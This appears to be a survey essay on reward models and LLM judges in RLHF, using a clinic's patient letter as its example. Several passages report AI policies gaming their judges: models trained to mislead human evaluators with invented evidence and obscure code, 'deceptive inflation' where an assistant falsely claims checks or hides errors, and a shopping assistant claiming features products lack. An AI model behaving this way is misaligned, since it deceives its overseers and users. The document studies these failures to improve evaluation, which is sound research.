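| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2, as pairs | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

Accuracy alone would give a developer no reason to choose between Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B as judges. When each judge supplied the reward for training a copy of the same 8-billion-parameter policy, the reward rose steadily in both runs. But the policy's average score on eight tests rose from 53.9 to 59.1 with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

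Lai and colleagues explain the difference by "spurious correctness", the share of correct verdicts that rest on a wrong reason. A judge might correctly prefer the letter that names warning signs, but only because that letter uses bullet points. The benchmark would count the verdict as correct, but a policy trained with this judge would learn to write bullet points. To measure spurious correctness, the researchers had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each pair and check whether the judge's reasoning identified the same decisive difference.

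They then counted a verdict as correct only if its reasoning passed too. This stricter score correlated at 0.92 to 0.96 with the trained policies' results, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for plain accuracy. Those figures cover only a handful of judges, and RRM-32B has a large effect on them. Without it, the published averages for the other six policies give correlations on HelpSteer3 of about 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for the stricter score. So accuracy was a reasonable guide to most of these judges, but not to RRM-32B, which did the most damage.

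The researchers also used the check to repair the judge during training. Ordinary training, which rewards a judge for every right verdict, raised the 14-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on HelpSteer3 to 75.5% but increased spurious correctness to 46.9%. When the judge was rewarded only if its reasoning also matched the reference, accuracy reached 76.3% and spurious correctness fell to 29.2%. The policy's average rose to 61.7, compared with 59.4 after ordinary judge training. The method needs a reference explanation for every training pair and a 120-billion-parameter model to check the judge's reasoning throughout training.

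All of the policy's gain came from three conversational tests. Its scores on the other five, which cover mathematics, science, code and precise instructions, fell slightly. One of the three was Arena-Hard, on which Liu and colleagues' deceptive policy also did very well. The repair can't correct errors in the reference explanations, and a judge could learn to write the expected reason while deciding on some other basis.

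### A perfect ranking that teaches slowly

Three letters are enough to see why a perfectly accurate judge can still teach slowly, as Razin and colleagues proved. Suppose the policy is equally likely to write each of them:

| Letter | True quality | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.52 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.48 | 0.2 |

Judge 1 ranks all three pairs correctly. Judge 2 reverses B and C, so its accuracy is 67%. In the simplest form of training, the policy has one adjustable number per letter, and each number changes in proportion to the letter's probability times its score above average. With three equally likely letters, each letter's probability then starts to change at the rate

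$$\frac{r - \bar r}{9}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average score. Multiplying each rate by the letter's true quality and adding up gives the speed at which the average letter improves. For judge 1 this is 0.02/9, or about 0.002. For judge 2 it is (0.5 − 0.15)/9, or about 0.039, which is 17.5 times as fast. Judge 2's mistake about B and C costs little because it still puts A far ahead. If it had put C far ahead, training would have been just as quick to make the letters worse.

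Whether normalising the scores helps depends on how the developer does it. Subtracting the group's average changes nothing, since the calculation already does that. Putting each judge's scores on a common overall scale may not help either. If judge 1 gives nonsense a score of −5, its scores already have a wide overall spread, but the policy never writes nonsense, and judge 1's scores for the three letters stay close together after rescaling.

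Dividing by the standard deviation within the group, as the advantage formula in *DeepSeek-R1* does, reverses the result. Judge 1's advantages become 1.22, 0 and −1.22, and judge 2's become 1.40, −0.84 and −0.56. The average letter now improves faster with judge 1, the accurate judge, at a rate of 0.136 compared with 0.109 for judge 2.

This fix doesn't always work. If judge 1 gives only whole marks out of ten, all three letters get a 5, and a group with equal scores provides no signal. If its scores vary by 0.05 from one reading to the next, the division magnifies those random differences along with the real ones. Razin and colleagues proved their theorem for training without this division, and their main experiments used an algorithm that subtracts an average but doesn't divide. They also ran DeepSeek's algorithm and say their conclusions apply to it, but the division can remove the problem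 when scores have no noise, as in the example.

In the main experiment, a large reward model supplied the gold scores, and a policy with 2.8 billion parameters was trained against several judges. One judge was a flattened copy of the gold model, with the same ranking but scores closer together. Training against it raised the gold reward much more slowly than training against less accurate judges. After one pass through the training prompts, the variance of a judge's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in gold reward. Accuracy on the policy's own answers had a correlation of −0.28, though the flattened judge pulls that figure down. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

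Accuracy becomes more important as training continues. Judges that produced fast early gains reached their limit sooner, and the gold reward could then fall. Only accuracy matters in best-of-n, because a judge that ranks every answer correctly picks the best one however close the scores are. This may partly explain why RewardBench 2 predicted best-of-16 results so much better than reinforcement learning results.

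The spread of a judge's scores also depends on the policy, since a judge may separate one model's likely answers well and another's poorly. Razin and colleagues tried four public reward models on several policies and found that the best one varied with the policy, so no single ranking of judges can be right for every developer.

### Answers that outgrow the judge

A judge that works well for the current policy may work less well after the policy improves. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026, not the team that investigated Chatbot Arena) tested this on difficult mathematics problems in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*. They sorted nine models into a weak group, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and a strong group, which solved 42% to 50%. Each test item paired a right answer with a wrong one from the same model. The researchers trained each of three judge models in three ways,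 and counted a verdict as correct only if the judge chose the right answer in both orders.

All nine judges trained on weak models' answers did worse on strong models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. The mismatch between training and use seems to matter more than any added difficulty in judging strong models' answers, whose mistakes may be subtler. In eight of the nine cases, judges trained on strong answers did better on strong answers than on weak ones.

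The cleaner comparison tests old and new judges on the same answers. On strong models' answers, the new judges, which were trained on such answers, beat the older ones in all nine cases, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. On weak models' answers, they did nearly as well as the older judges, with differences between −3.3 and +2.1 points. A developer who updates a judge therefore loses little by using it on older models too.

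In 17 of 18 comparisons, judges did worse on questions that were absent from their training, by up to 10.2 points. The largest of the three models usually dropped the most.

These figures may understate what happens during reinforcement learning. The strong models in the study had improved for reasons unrelated to the judges, but a policy in training moves towards answers that its own judge overrates.

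### Fresh comparisons

A KL penalty, an ensemble or a stronger grader can slow the decline, but none of them gives the judge information about the policy's new behavior, as fresh comparisons of the current policy's answers do. Christiano and colleagues collected such comparisons throughout training for their simulated robots. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic did the same for a chatbot in 2022, updating both the reward model and the policy about once a week with new human feedback.

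Razin and colleagues tested what reward models gain from comparisons of the starting policy's own answers. They trained five reward models on the same prompts but varied the share of prompts with such comparisons. The remaining comparisons used other models' answers, taken from UltraFeedback.

| Comparisons of the policy's own answers | Variance of the scores | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
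|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Half | 0.56 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| All | 0.63 | 66.0% | 63.0% |

On a benchmark made from other models' answers, the first judge would score highest and the last one lowest. For training the policy, the ranking should be reversed, because training uses the judge only on the policy's own answers. Judges that were accurate elsewhere but poor on those answers produced worse policies and tended to cause reward hacking. Mixing the two sources in equal parts gave most of the benefit with almost no loss of accuracy elsewhere.

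A developer doesn't have to train a new judge from scratch each time. Singh and colleagues took judges trained on weak models' answers and continued their training on strong models' answers. Before the continued training, judges trained only on strong answers had scored 7.0, 4.3 and 4.4 points higher than these judges on strong answers. Afterward, the gaps were 3.3, 0.0 and 0.7 points.

Most of the expense is in the labels. Singh and colleagues used problems with known solutions, so their labels cost almost nothing, but a clinic would have to pay nurses or physicians to label every new round of letters. The labels also become less reliable as the policy improves and its answers grow more alike, as Stiennon and colleagues found with summaries.

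If the people comparing answers share a bias, new comparisons don't remove it. ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings, for example, were fresh feedback on current answers, and OpenAI believes they helped make the model more sycophantic.

### A judge trained on one policy's answers

In *RLLM*, Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues at Meta use a large model to label the examples that train a judge. The policy is Qwen3-1.7B, and the judge is Qwen3-32B, which reasons before it gives a score. The policy first writes 16 answers to each problem in a set whose solutions, such as equations, are hard for a simple program to compare. GPT-OSS-120B marks each answer right or wrong, and the researchers balance the two groups to get 18,774 examples. Reinforcement learning then rewards the judge whenever its verdict matches the mark, and the trained judge supplies the rewards for the policy.

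| Judge used to train the policy | Average on five mathematics competitions |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 35.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model | 36.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 41.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on the policy's answers | 43.4% |

Skywork-Reward-V2 had the highest score on RewardBench 2 but produced almost no gain here. Most of the improvement came from using a large judge that reasons, since Qwen3-32B supplied 6.7 of the 8.2 points without any special training. Training the judge added 1.5 points on average. Scores rose by 6.6 points on one competition and fell by 3.5 on another, so the benefit of this step is less certain than the average suggests.

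Whether a judge helped the policy improve depended on which model had written the answers it was trained on. The researchers also trained two judges on answers from other models, one weaker than the policy and one stronger. Both became more accurate on answers like those in their own training data, but neither improved the policy further. Facebook Research's *Unified Post-Training via On-Policy-Trained Language Model as a Reward Model*, a summary of the project, says this was because the judges generalised poorly to other kinds of answers.

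The judge also has to be considerably more capable than the policy. When Whitehouse and colleagues trained a second copy of Qwen3-1.7B to judge the first copy's answers, the judge's accuracy rose only from 56.6% to 56.9%. The same training raised the 32-billion-parameter judge's accuracy from 70.3% to 81.1%. A company whose policy is already its most capable model would have no larger judge to use.

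Training the large judge took 128 high-end graphics processors, and training the small policy took another 64. The judge learns from the starting policy's answers and stays fixed while the policy changes, so it can go out of date, as Singh and colleagues measured. Any mistakes GPT-OSS-120B makes in marking also become part of the judge's training.

The researchers tested the trained judge only on mathematics and physics. For ordinary chat requests, they used an untrained copy of Qwen3-1.7B to compare the policy's answers in pairs. This method matched or beat two reward models on most measures, but it doesn't show that training a judge on the policy's answers would help with tasks that have no correct solution, such as writing a letter.

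### Hiding part of the rubric

For a rubric judge, a repair that takes fewer resources is to vary which criteria count. In *Rubric Dropout*, the training program randomly removes a share of each rubric's criteria at every step, always keeping at least three, and calculates the reward from the rest. The policy then can't rely on any one criterion to add to its reward every time.

The earlier rubric for the patient's letter had four criteria. With all four, letter A scored 0.76 and letter B scored 0.69. Without the criterion on warning signs, A scores 1.0 and B scores 0.59. Without the criterion on false reassurance, A scores 0.65 and B scores 1.0. If the program hid the warning-signs criterion when scoring A and the false-reassurance criterion when scoring B, both would score 1.0 and the comparison would be useless. The program must therefore hide the same criteria for every answer to the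 same prompt.

Hiding criteria doesn't change which answers training favours on average over many steps, at least before the algorithm standardises the scores, but it makes some advantages noisier than others. Suppose a letter's unstandardised advantage is 1.0 and the program hides each criterion half the time. The advantage then averages 0.5, however many criteria it comes from. Its standard deviation is 0.5 if it comes from a single criterion, but only 0.16 if it comes equally from ten. This noise should slow the learning of one-criterion tricks more than it slows broad improvement, though the paper offers this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

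The researchers trained policies with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about twenty times as much, was the gold judge on two other sets of questions. The table gives average gold scores for the largest policy over steps 400 to 600, after the peak.

| Criteria hidden | Medicine (HealthBench-Hard) | Science (ResearchQA) |
|---|---|---|
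| None | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 57.4% |

The largest gains across model sizes were 3 points in medicine, for a 4-billion-parameter policy, and 7 points in science. Hiding 60% of the criteria gave slightly worse results in medicine than hiding none. The method changes one line of the reward function and needs no extra calls to the judge, because the judge still marks every criterion and the program ignores some of the marks.

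Dropout mostly slows the decline in gold score. In science, the largest policy's score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria hidden. The peaks differed by no more than 2.3 points, so a developer with a good stopping signal, perhaps the self-internalisation gap, might get much of the same benefit by ending the run near the peak. Each condition had only one run, so the smaller differences could be chance.

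Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria are both about clear organisation, hiding each one independently on half the steps removes both on only a quarter of them. Grouping similar criteria and hiding them together removes both on half the steps, and this improved the gold scores further.

Rubric dropout can't add a criterion that was never in the rubric or correct how the judge applies the criteria that remain. For the largest policy in medicine, hiding half the criteria during training reduced the share of all criteria that the training judge credited but the gold judge rejected only from 40.4% to 37.2%. Because the gold judge also uses rubrics, its scores could miss the bloated answers that Mahmoud and colleagues' panel judged unfavorably without the rubric.

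### Attacking a rubric before training

Missing criteria are the target of RubricArmor, which Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, designed to repair a rubric before any policy trains on it. It alternates between attack and repair for up to seven rounds:

- A language model writes an answer that should get full marks despite a serious fault. A grader confirms the full marks, and a quality judge confirms the fault.
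- A repair model rewrites the rubric to catch the fault. The new version replaces the old one only if the faulty answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria have survived.

An attacker might write a six-page version of the patient's letter that meets all four criteria but puts the warning signs at the end. The repair could limit the length and require the warning signs to come first. The process stops early after three rounds in a row without an accepted change.

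Yang and colleagues tested the finished rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs. A judge using them picked the better answer 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 74.0% for the next best method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the system looked for weaknesses in the rubric without writing out complete faulty answers, and 72.8% when it wrote answers without trying to exploit the rubric.

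Accuracy doesn't reliably predict how well training will go, so the reinforcement learning results are more useful. Across three policies, RubricArmor's rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 settings. The extra work happens once per prompt, but each round can require five model roles, so a large training set would need many model calls.

The same small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, wrote the attacks, judged the faults and made the repairs, so a fault it doesn't detect will survive every round. If it took a lack of trials to mean that a drug had no effect, as the rubric writer in *ImpossibleRubrics* did, it would be unlikely to attack a criterion that rewarded that answer. The repaired rubric also stays fixed during training, when the policy can produce far more answers than the seven rounds of attack did. A grader that treats meeting part of a criterion as meeting all of it can still misread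 the new wording.

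## What a manufactured judge can and cannot stand in for

Training against a judge makes sense only if judging the work is easier than doing it. The clinic uses a judge because a nurse who would struggle to write the best letter to the dizzy patient may still be able to pick the better of two. If the clinic could readily produce excellent letters, it would train its model to imitate them instead.

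### Recognising a good answer

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei (2025) generalizes this argument, proposing that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes many attempts to solve but is trivial to check, and anyone can quickly tell whether a site like Instagram works, though a team of engineers needs years to write its code. Wei lists five properties that help: everyone agrees what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the verdicts closely match solution quality, and the checker can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

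A learned judge can score a letter in seconds, score thousands at once, and rank them by score. But it can't make people agree on what a good letter is, and its speed doesn't make its scores reflect quality.

Wei also gives examples where checking is no easier than doing. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes as much work as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and testing a diet of only bison and broccoli takes years, far longer than proposing it. The letter makes factual claims, like the essay, and gives advice whose effects appear later, like the diet.

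The best-known evidence that choosing between outputs is enough to train a model comes from Stiennon and colleagues' work on summaries. Labellers mostly preferred the trained policy's summaries to human-written ones, and nobody had to write a better summary to train it. But the labellers could read the whole post, so they had everything they needed to judge a summary. The study also measured success by the same kind of preference that had trained the policy.

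The rules of sudoku also catch every wrong grid, even one designed to look right. But a nurse who reliably picks the better of two ordinary letters may do worse once training selects for letters that she overrates.

### Stories that the judge never read

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training from human feedback (RLHF) teaches a model to get people to accept wrong answers. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of the same size wrote programs for difficult problems. The researchers knew which answers and programs were right, but trained the models on weaker signals.

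For the stories, separate runs used two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For the programs, the reward depended on whether the code passed the problem's two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people usually check a program with two or three simple tests of their own.

Then 35 people had three minutes to judge each story answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. The table shows how often they approved wrong answers, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

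| Task and training reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward model from Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while accuracy barely changed. The trained story model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that the students found hard to follow. They relied on their own tests instead, and wrong programs could pass all of them. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on the untrained model's, so a lack of effort doesn't explain their mistakes.

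A later critique changes how the story results should be interpreted. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) examined the code and found that the reward models had received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story. The policy had received only the beginning of each story, which GPT-4o judged insufficient to answer the question in about 86% to 88% of cases. If the policy can't know the answer and the reward model can't check it, the policy can learn little besides how to persuade.

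Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward. They used a newer model, had it reason before answering, and gave both the policy and the judge the full stories. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but again withheld the full stories, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

The critics reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. Their criticism also applies less to the programming result, because the length limit cut off only about 30% of the problems. In a reply published with the critique on the forum LessWrong, the original researchers say they withheld the story from the judge on purpose, because people with limited time can't check a long text either. They add that cutting off long inputs is common in practice.

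The dispute is mostly about how typical the setup was. On either account, a judge that can't see what makes an answer right scores how plausible it sounds, and training then makes answers sound more plausible. Wen and colleagues' control supports this, because models trained on true correctness became more accurate and misled people far less often. The remedy is to give the judge the source and enough time to use it, which for the letter means the patient's record and a reliable leaflet about the tablet.

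### A judge that sees only the letter

A judge may also need to know what a system did before it wrote its answer. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study a judge who sees part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and prefers whatever has the higher expected value under that belief. Let $s$ be what happened, $o(s)$ what the judge saw of it, $G$ the true value and $B$ the judge's belief. Ordinary training then learns

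$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o(s))\, G(s')$$

and the policy that maximises this is the one whose behaviour looks best to the judge.

Their examples involve an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages from the log that the judge reads. Something similar could happen at the clinic if the assistant is supposed to look up the patient's other medicines before it writes, but the judge reads only the letter. Suppose a letter saying the assistant checked them is worth 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false. A judge that gives the statement probability $q$ of being true values the letter at $q-(1-q)$, or $2q-1$.

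On a day when the records are unavailable, the assistant can admit that it couldn't check. That answer is worth 0.3, and the judge also values it at 0.3. The false claim looks better to the judge whenever $q$ is above 0.65. Lang and colleagues call the result deceptive inflation, meaning that the policy scores higher by making the judge overestimate its performance.

A less trusting judge causes a different problem. When the records are available, the assistant can prove that it checked them by pasting four pages of entries into the letter, which lowers the letter's true value from 1 to 0.6. The judge scores this higher than the plain, true statement whenever $q$ is below 0.8. This is overjustification, where the policy gives up real value to correct the judge's underestimate of its behavior. With these numbers, no level of trust avoids both problems, and if $q$ is between 0.65 and 0.8, the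 assistant learns both behaviors.

Lang and colleagues prove a general version, which assumes that the judge always sees the same thing when the same thing happens. Under that assumption, a policy that looks best to the judge but isn't must show deceptive inflation or overjustification relative to any truly best policy that looks worse to the judge.

A developer who knew exactly what the judge saw and believed could try to correct for it, but that knowledge isn't always enough. If $q$ is 0.9, the developer can learn from unlimited comparisons only that letters claiming a check are worth 0.8 on average. Values of 1 for a true claim and −1 for a false one fit this, but so do 0 for a true claim and 8 for a false one, and a policy trained on the second set would lie whenever it could. Lang and colleagues tried the correction in four small simulations where ordinary training had failed. It found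 the best policy in three, one of which they attribute to luck.

Showing the judge a record of what the assistant looked up would remove the guesswork. Such logs can run to thousands of lines, so one suggested option is to combine a few judgments based on the full log with many based on only part of it.

### Ratings before and after the outcome

A judge that reads a log can't see what happens after the log ends. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem with a shopping assistant. A shopper needs a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and only the assistant can see the features of the three products on offer. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the feature scores −1. Otherwise, the score is the price of the cheapest product with the feature divided by the price the shopper paid. For example, a suitable television bought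 for $1,000 scores 0.8 if the cheapest suitable one costs $800.

A language model played the shopper and supplied the comparisons used to train the assistant. When the shopper gave its verdict right after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while the true score fell below zero, as the assistant learned to claim features that the products lacked. In Liang and colleagues' method, the simulated shopper gives its verdict after deciding what to buy and learning whether the product meets the requirement.

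The researchers next had 200 people use assistants trained in these two ways:

| Result with human shoppers | Trained on immediate verdicts | Trained on verdicts after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction at the end of the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company comparing the two assistants by their end-of-chat ratings would have found almost no difference. Those ratings measure an early impression, which a false promise can improve as easily as good advice can.

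Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator doesn't have to be accurate, because the assistant's words don't influence the simulated outcome, so the assistant gains nothing by raising false hopes. That protects against flattery but not against every mistake. If a simulator wrongly treated stopping blood-pressure tablets as harmless, the assistant would earn high ratings for telling patients to stop. In the shop example, working out the outcome took little more than looking up a feature in a list. A patient's next month is much harder to simulate, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long chains of consequences need a more adaptive method.

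The clinic could get the missing information by following up with real patients. After a month, it could collect ratings again and take blood-pressure readings, but it would need many patients for each kind of advice to distinguish the letter's effect from chance.

### Grading a model that knows as much as the judge

Even a judge given all the relevant information may be no more accurate than the model it grades. Developers face this problem with their newest and best models. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier: LLM as Judge Won't Beat Twice the Data* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model, no method of correcting its verdicts can more than halve the number of true labels needed to measure how good the model is.

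A simple case shows where the factor of two comes from. A clinic wants to know what share of a model's answers to yes-or-no questions are right. Physicians mark a random sample of $n$ answers, and the judge marks those and a practically unlimited number of others. If the judge passes fewer answers in the sample than elsewhere, the sample was probably a hard one, so the clinic adjusts the physicians' average upwards. With the best size of adjustment, the variance of the estimate is

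$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,(1-\rho^2)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the physicians' marks and $\rho$ is the correlation between their marks and the judge's. Getting the same precision from half the labels therefore requires $\rho^2 = 1/2$.

Suppose the judge answers each question itself and passes the model's answer if the two agree. Let $a$ be the share of questions that both get right, $b$ the share that only the model gets right, $c$ the share that only the judge gets right, and $d$ the share that both get wrong. Then

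$$\rho^2 = \frac{(ac-bd)^2}{(a+b)(c+d)(a+d)(b+c)}$$

If the judge's marks tend to rise with the physicians', $ac$ is larger than $bd$, so the numerator of $\rho^2$ is at most $a^2c^2$. If the judge is no more accurate than the model, $c \le b$, so the last bracket in the denominator is at least $2c$. The other three brackets are at least $a$, $c$ and $a$, so the denominator is at least $2a^2c^2$ and $\rho^2$ can't exceed 1/2.

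If the model and the judge are each right 90% of the time and err independently, $\rho^2$ is 0.39, and the clinic needs 610 labels instead of 1,000. If they share more of their mistakes, so that both are wrong on 5% of questions instead of 1%, $\rho^2$ drops to 0.20, and the clinic needs 800. A judge that was right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would cut the number of labels to about 100. Dorner and colleagues found that savings in practice were smaller than the theoretical limit.

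A judge in this position measures whether an answer matches the one it would have given, so it passes mistakes it would have made and fails answers better than its own. This limit applies to measuring a model and doesn't rule out using a weaker judge to help train a stronger policy. It also assumes that the judge marks answers no more accurately than the model produces them, so it doesn't apply to a judge that can check answers it couldn't have produced. Whether a judge can do this depends largely on whether Wei's asymmetry holds for the task. The asymmetry sometimes fails even for easy tasks, as when GPT-4 accepted wrong answers to elementary mathematics problems that it could solve.

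Another way to correct a judge is to estimate how often it passes right answers and how often it passes wrong ones, and build both rates into the calculation, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) does. These rates can go out of date. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and the judge passes 90% of the right ones and 41% of the wrong ones, or 65.5% of all answers. If training then raises that 41% to 65%, much as it did for Wen and colleagues' human judges, the overall pass rate rises to 77.5%. A calculation with the old rates would give 74% as the share of right answers, when it is still 50%. Only new labels from people who know the answers would reveal the change.

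### Three voting rules and three winners

More labels don't settle the matter when people disagree about what a good letter is. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, want developers to handle such disagreement openly, using social choice theory, the study of how groups can turn individual preferences into a joint decision. They give an example with 23 voters and three options, which could equally be three letters:

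| Number of people | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

Ordinary reward-model training implicitly uses the Borda count, under which C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, the letter with the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. In pairwise comparisons, majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The ranked-pairs rule ignores the narrowest of these majorities, the one for A over B, so B wins.

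The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that any rule for combining people's rankings must either let one person decide everything or break at least one of a short list of reasonable conditions. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) covers similar results for methods of training from human feedback.

The Borda count's sensitivity to which other answers are in the dataset is a particular problem for chatbots, since two answers to the same prompt are often nearly identical. Suppose 52 of 100 people prefer letter A to letter B. If the dataset also includes a near-copy of B that everyone ranks just below B, and each person gives two points to their first choice and one to their second, A gets 104 points and B gets 148. B wins, although 52 people still prefer A to B.

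Conitzer and colleagues also ask whose preferences should count. Developers have mostly recruited labellers through online job sites, but the people affected by the letters are patients. The developer could instead select a representative group, as some governments do for citizens' assemblies. Each member could rank the answers, and the developer would combine the rankings by a rule chosen beforehand, then train the reward model on the result. Alternatively, a model could learn to predict how different kinds of people would rate an answer, and the developer could combine the predicted ratings of a representative population. Both methods need information that ordinary preference data lacks, especially who gave each label. When that information is missing, the judge's score averages the labellers' preferences, but nobody has decided how much each labeller's should count.

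Separate systems for separate groups would avoid some compromises, but Conitzer and colleagues warn that this could divide people unnecessarily and create systems with conflicting goals. They also say that a national government may need a single system for everyone.

### One written standard

A developer can avoid voting by writing down one standard and telling labellers to apply it, so that disagreement counts as error. Lang and colleagues assume a single fixed standard in their mathematics. They justify this assumption by citing cases where a constitution or similar document guides labellers' choices.

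There are good reasons to want this. A letter that calls fainting harmless is wrong however many people like it. A published standard, like a rubric, lets patients and regulators object to a particular line. Giving every evaluator an equal vote may also be the wrong ideal, and Conitzer and colleagues themselves note that a developer might reasonably give more weight to experienced evaluators.

But somebody has to write the standard, and the people who disagreed about the letters will disagree about the wording. Conitzer and colleagues make this point about Anthropic's original constitution, which its creators described as assembled "in a fairly ad-hoc way" for research. Labellers also have to interpret the standard. One physician may read an instruction not to alarm patients as a reason to leave out the word "stroke", and another may not. A single standard is much easier to defend on what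 the tablet does than on how much a frightened person should hear about it.

### How much better judges could fix

An optimist could accept these results and still argue that most of the judges failed because they lacked something a developer can supply. The judge in the story task lacked the story, the one at the clinic lacked a log, and the simulated shopper lacked information about what it had bought. Dorner and colleagues' limit no longer applies once the judge is more accurate than the model. A judge can be more accurate without being more intelligent, because a developer can give it an answer key, hidden tests, a search engine, and an hour of computing time for each letter.

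Wei similarly observes that preparation can make a tedious task easy to check, as a good set of test cases does for code. The physicians who wrote HealthBench's criteria did some of this preparation for medicine. Judges should also improve as language models do. A judge only has to stay accurate on the answers the current policy produces, for as long as the developer trains against it.

This is convincing for facts that exist when the judge gives its score. A judge with the right access can find out whether a statement about the tablet is true or whether the assistant opened the patient's record. It is less convincing when the check requires a list, made in advance, of everything that matters, since policies have met more of a rubric's criteria while getting worse overall.

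Outcomes are harder still, because the effects of a diet take years to establish. The clinic would probably have replaced the model that wrote the letters by the time it knew which ones had kept patients well. A better simulator could shorten the wait, but only by drawing on what someone had already learned from real patients.

Where people differ, a better judge could predict what each patient wants, so that one receives two plain sentences and another the full list of side effects. That works for choices that affect only the reader, but not for a rule that covers everyone, such as one on whether the model may ever advise a patient to stop a prescribed drug before speaking to a doctor. Even a judge that perfectly predicted how all 23 people rank the three letters would need a voting rule to combine their rankings, and the choice of rule would determine whether A, B or C won.
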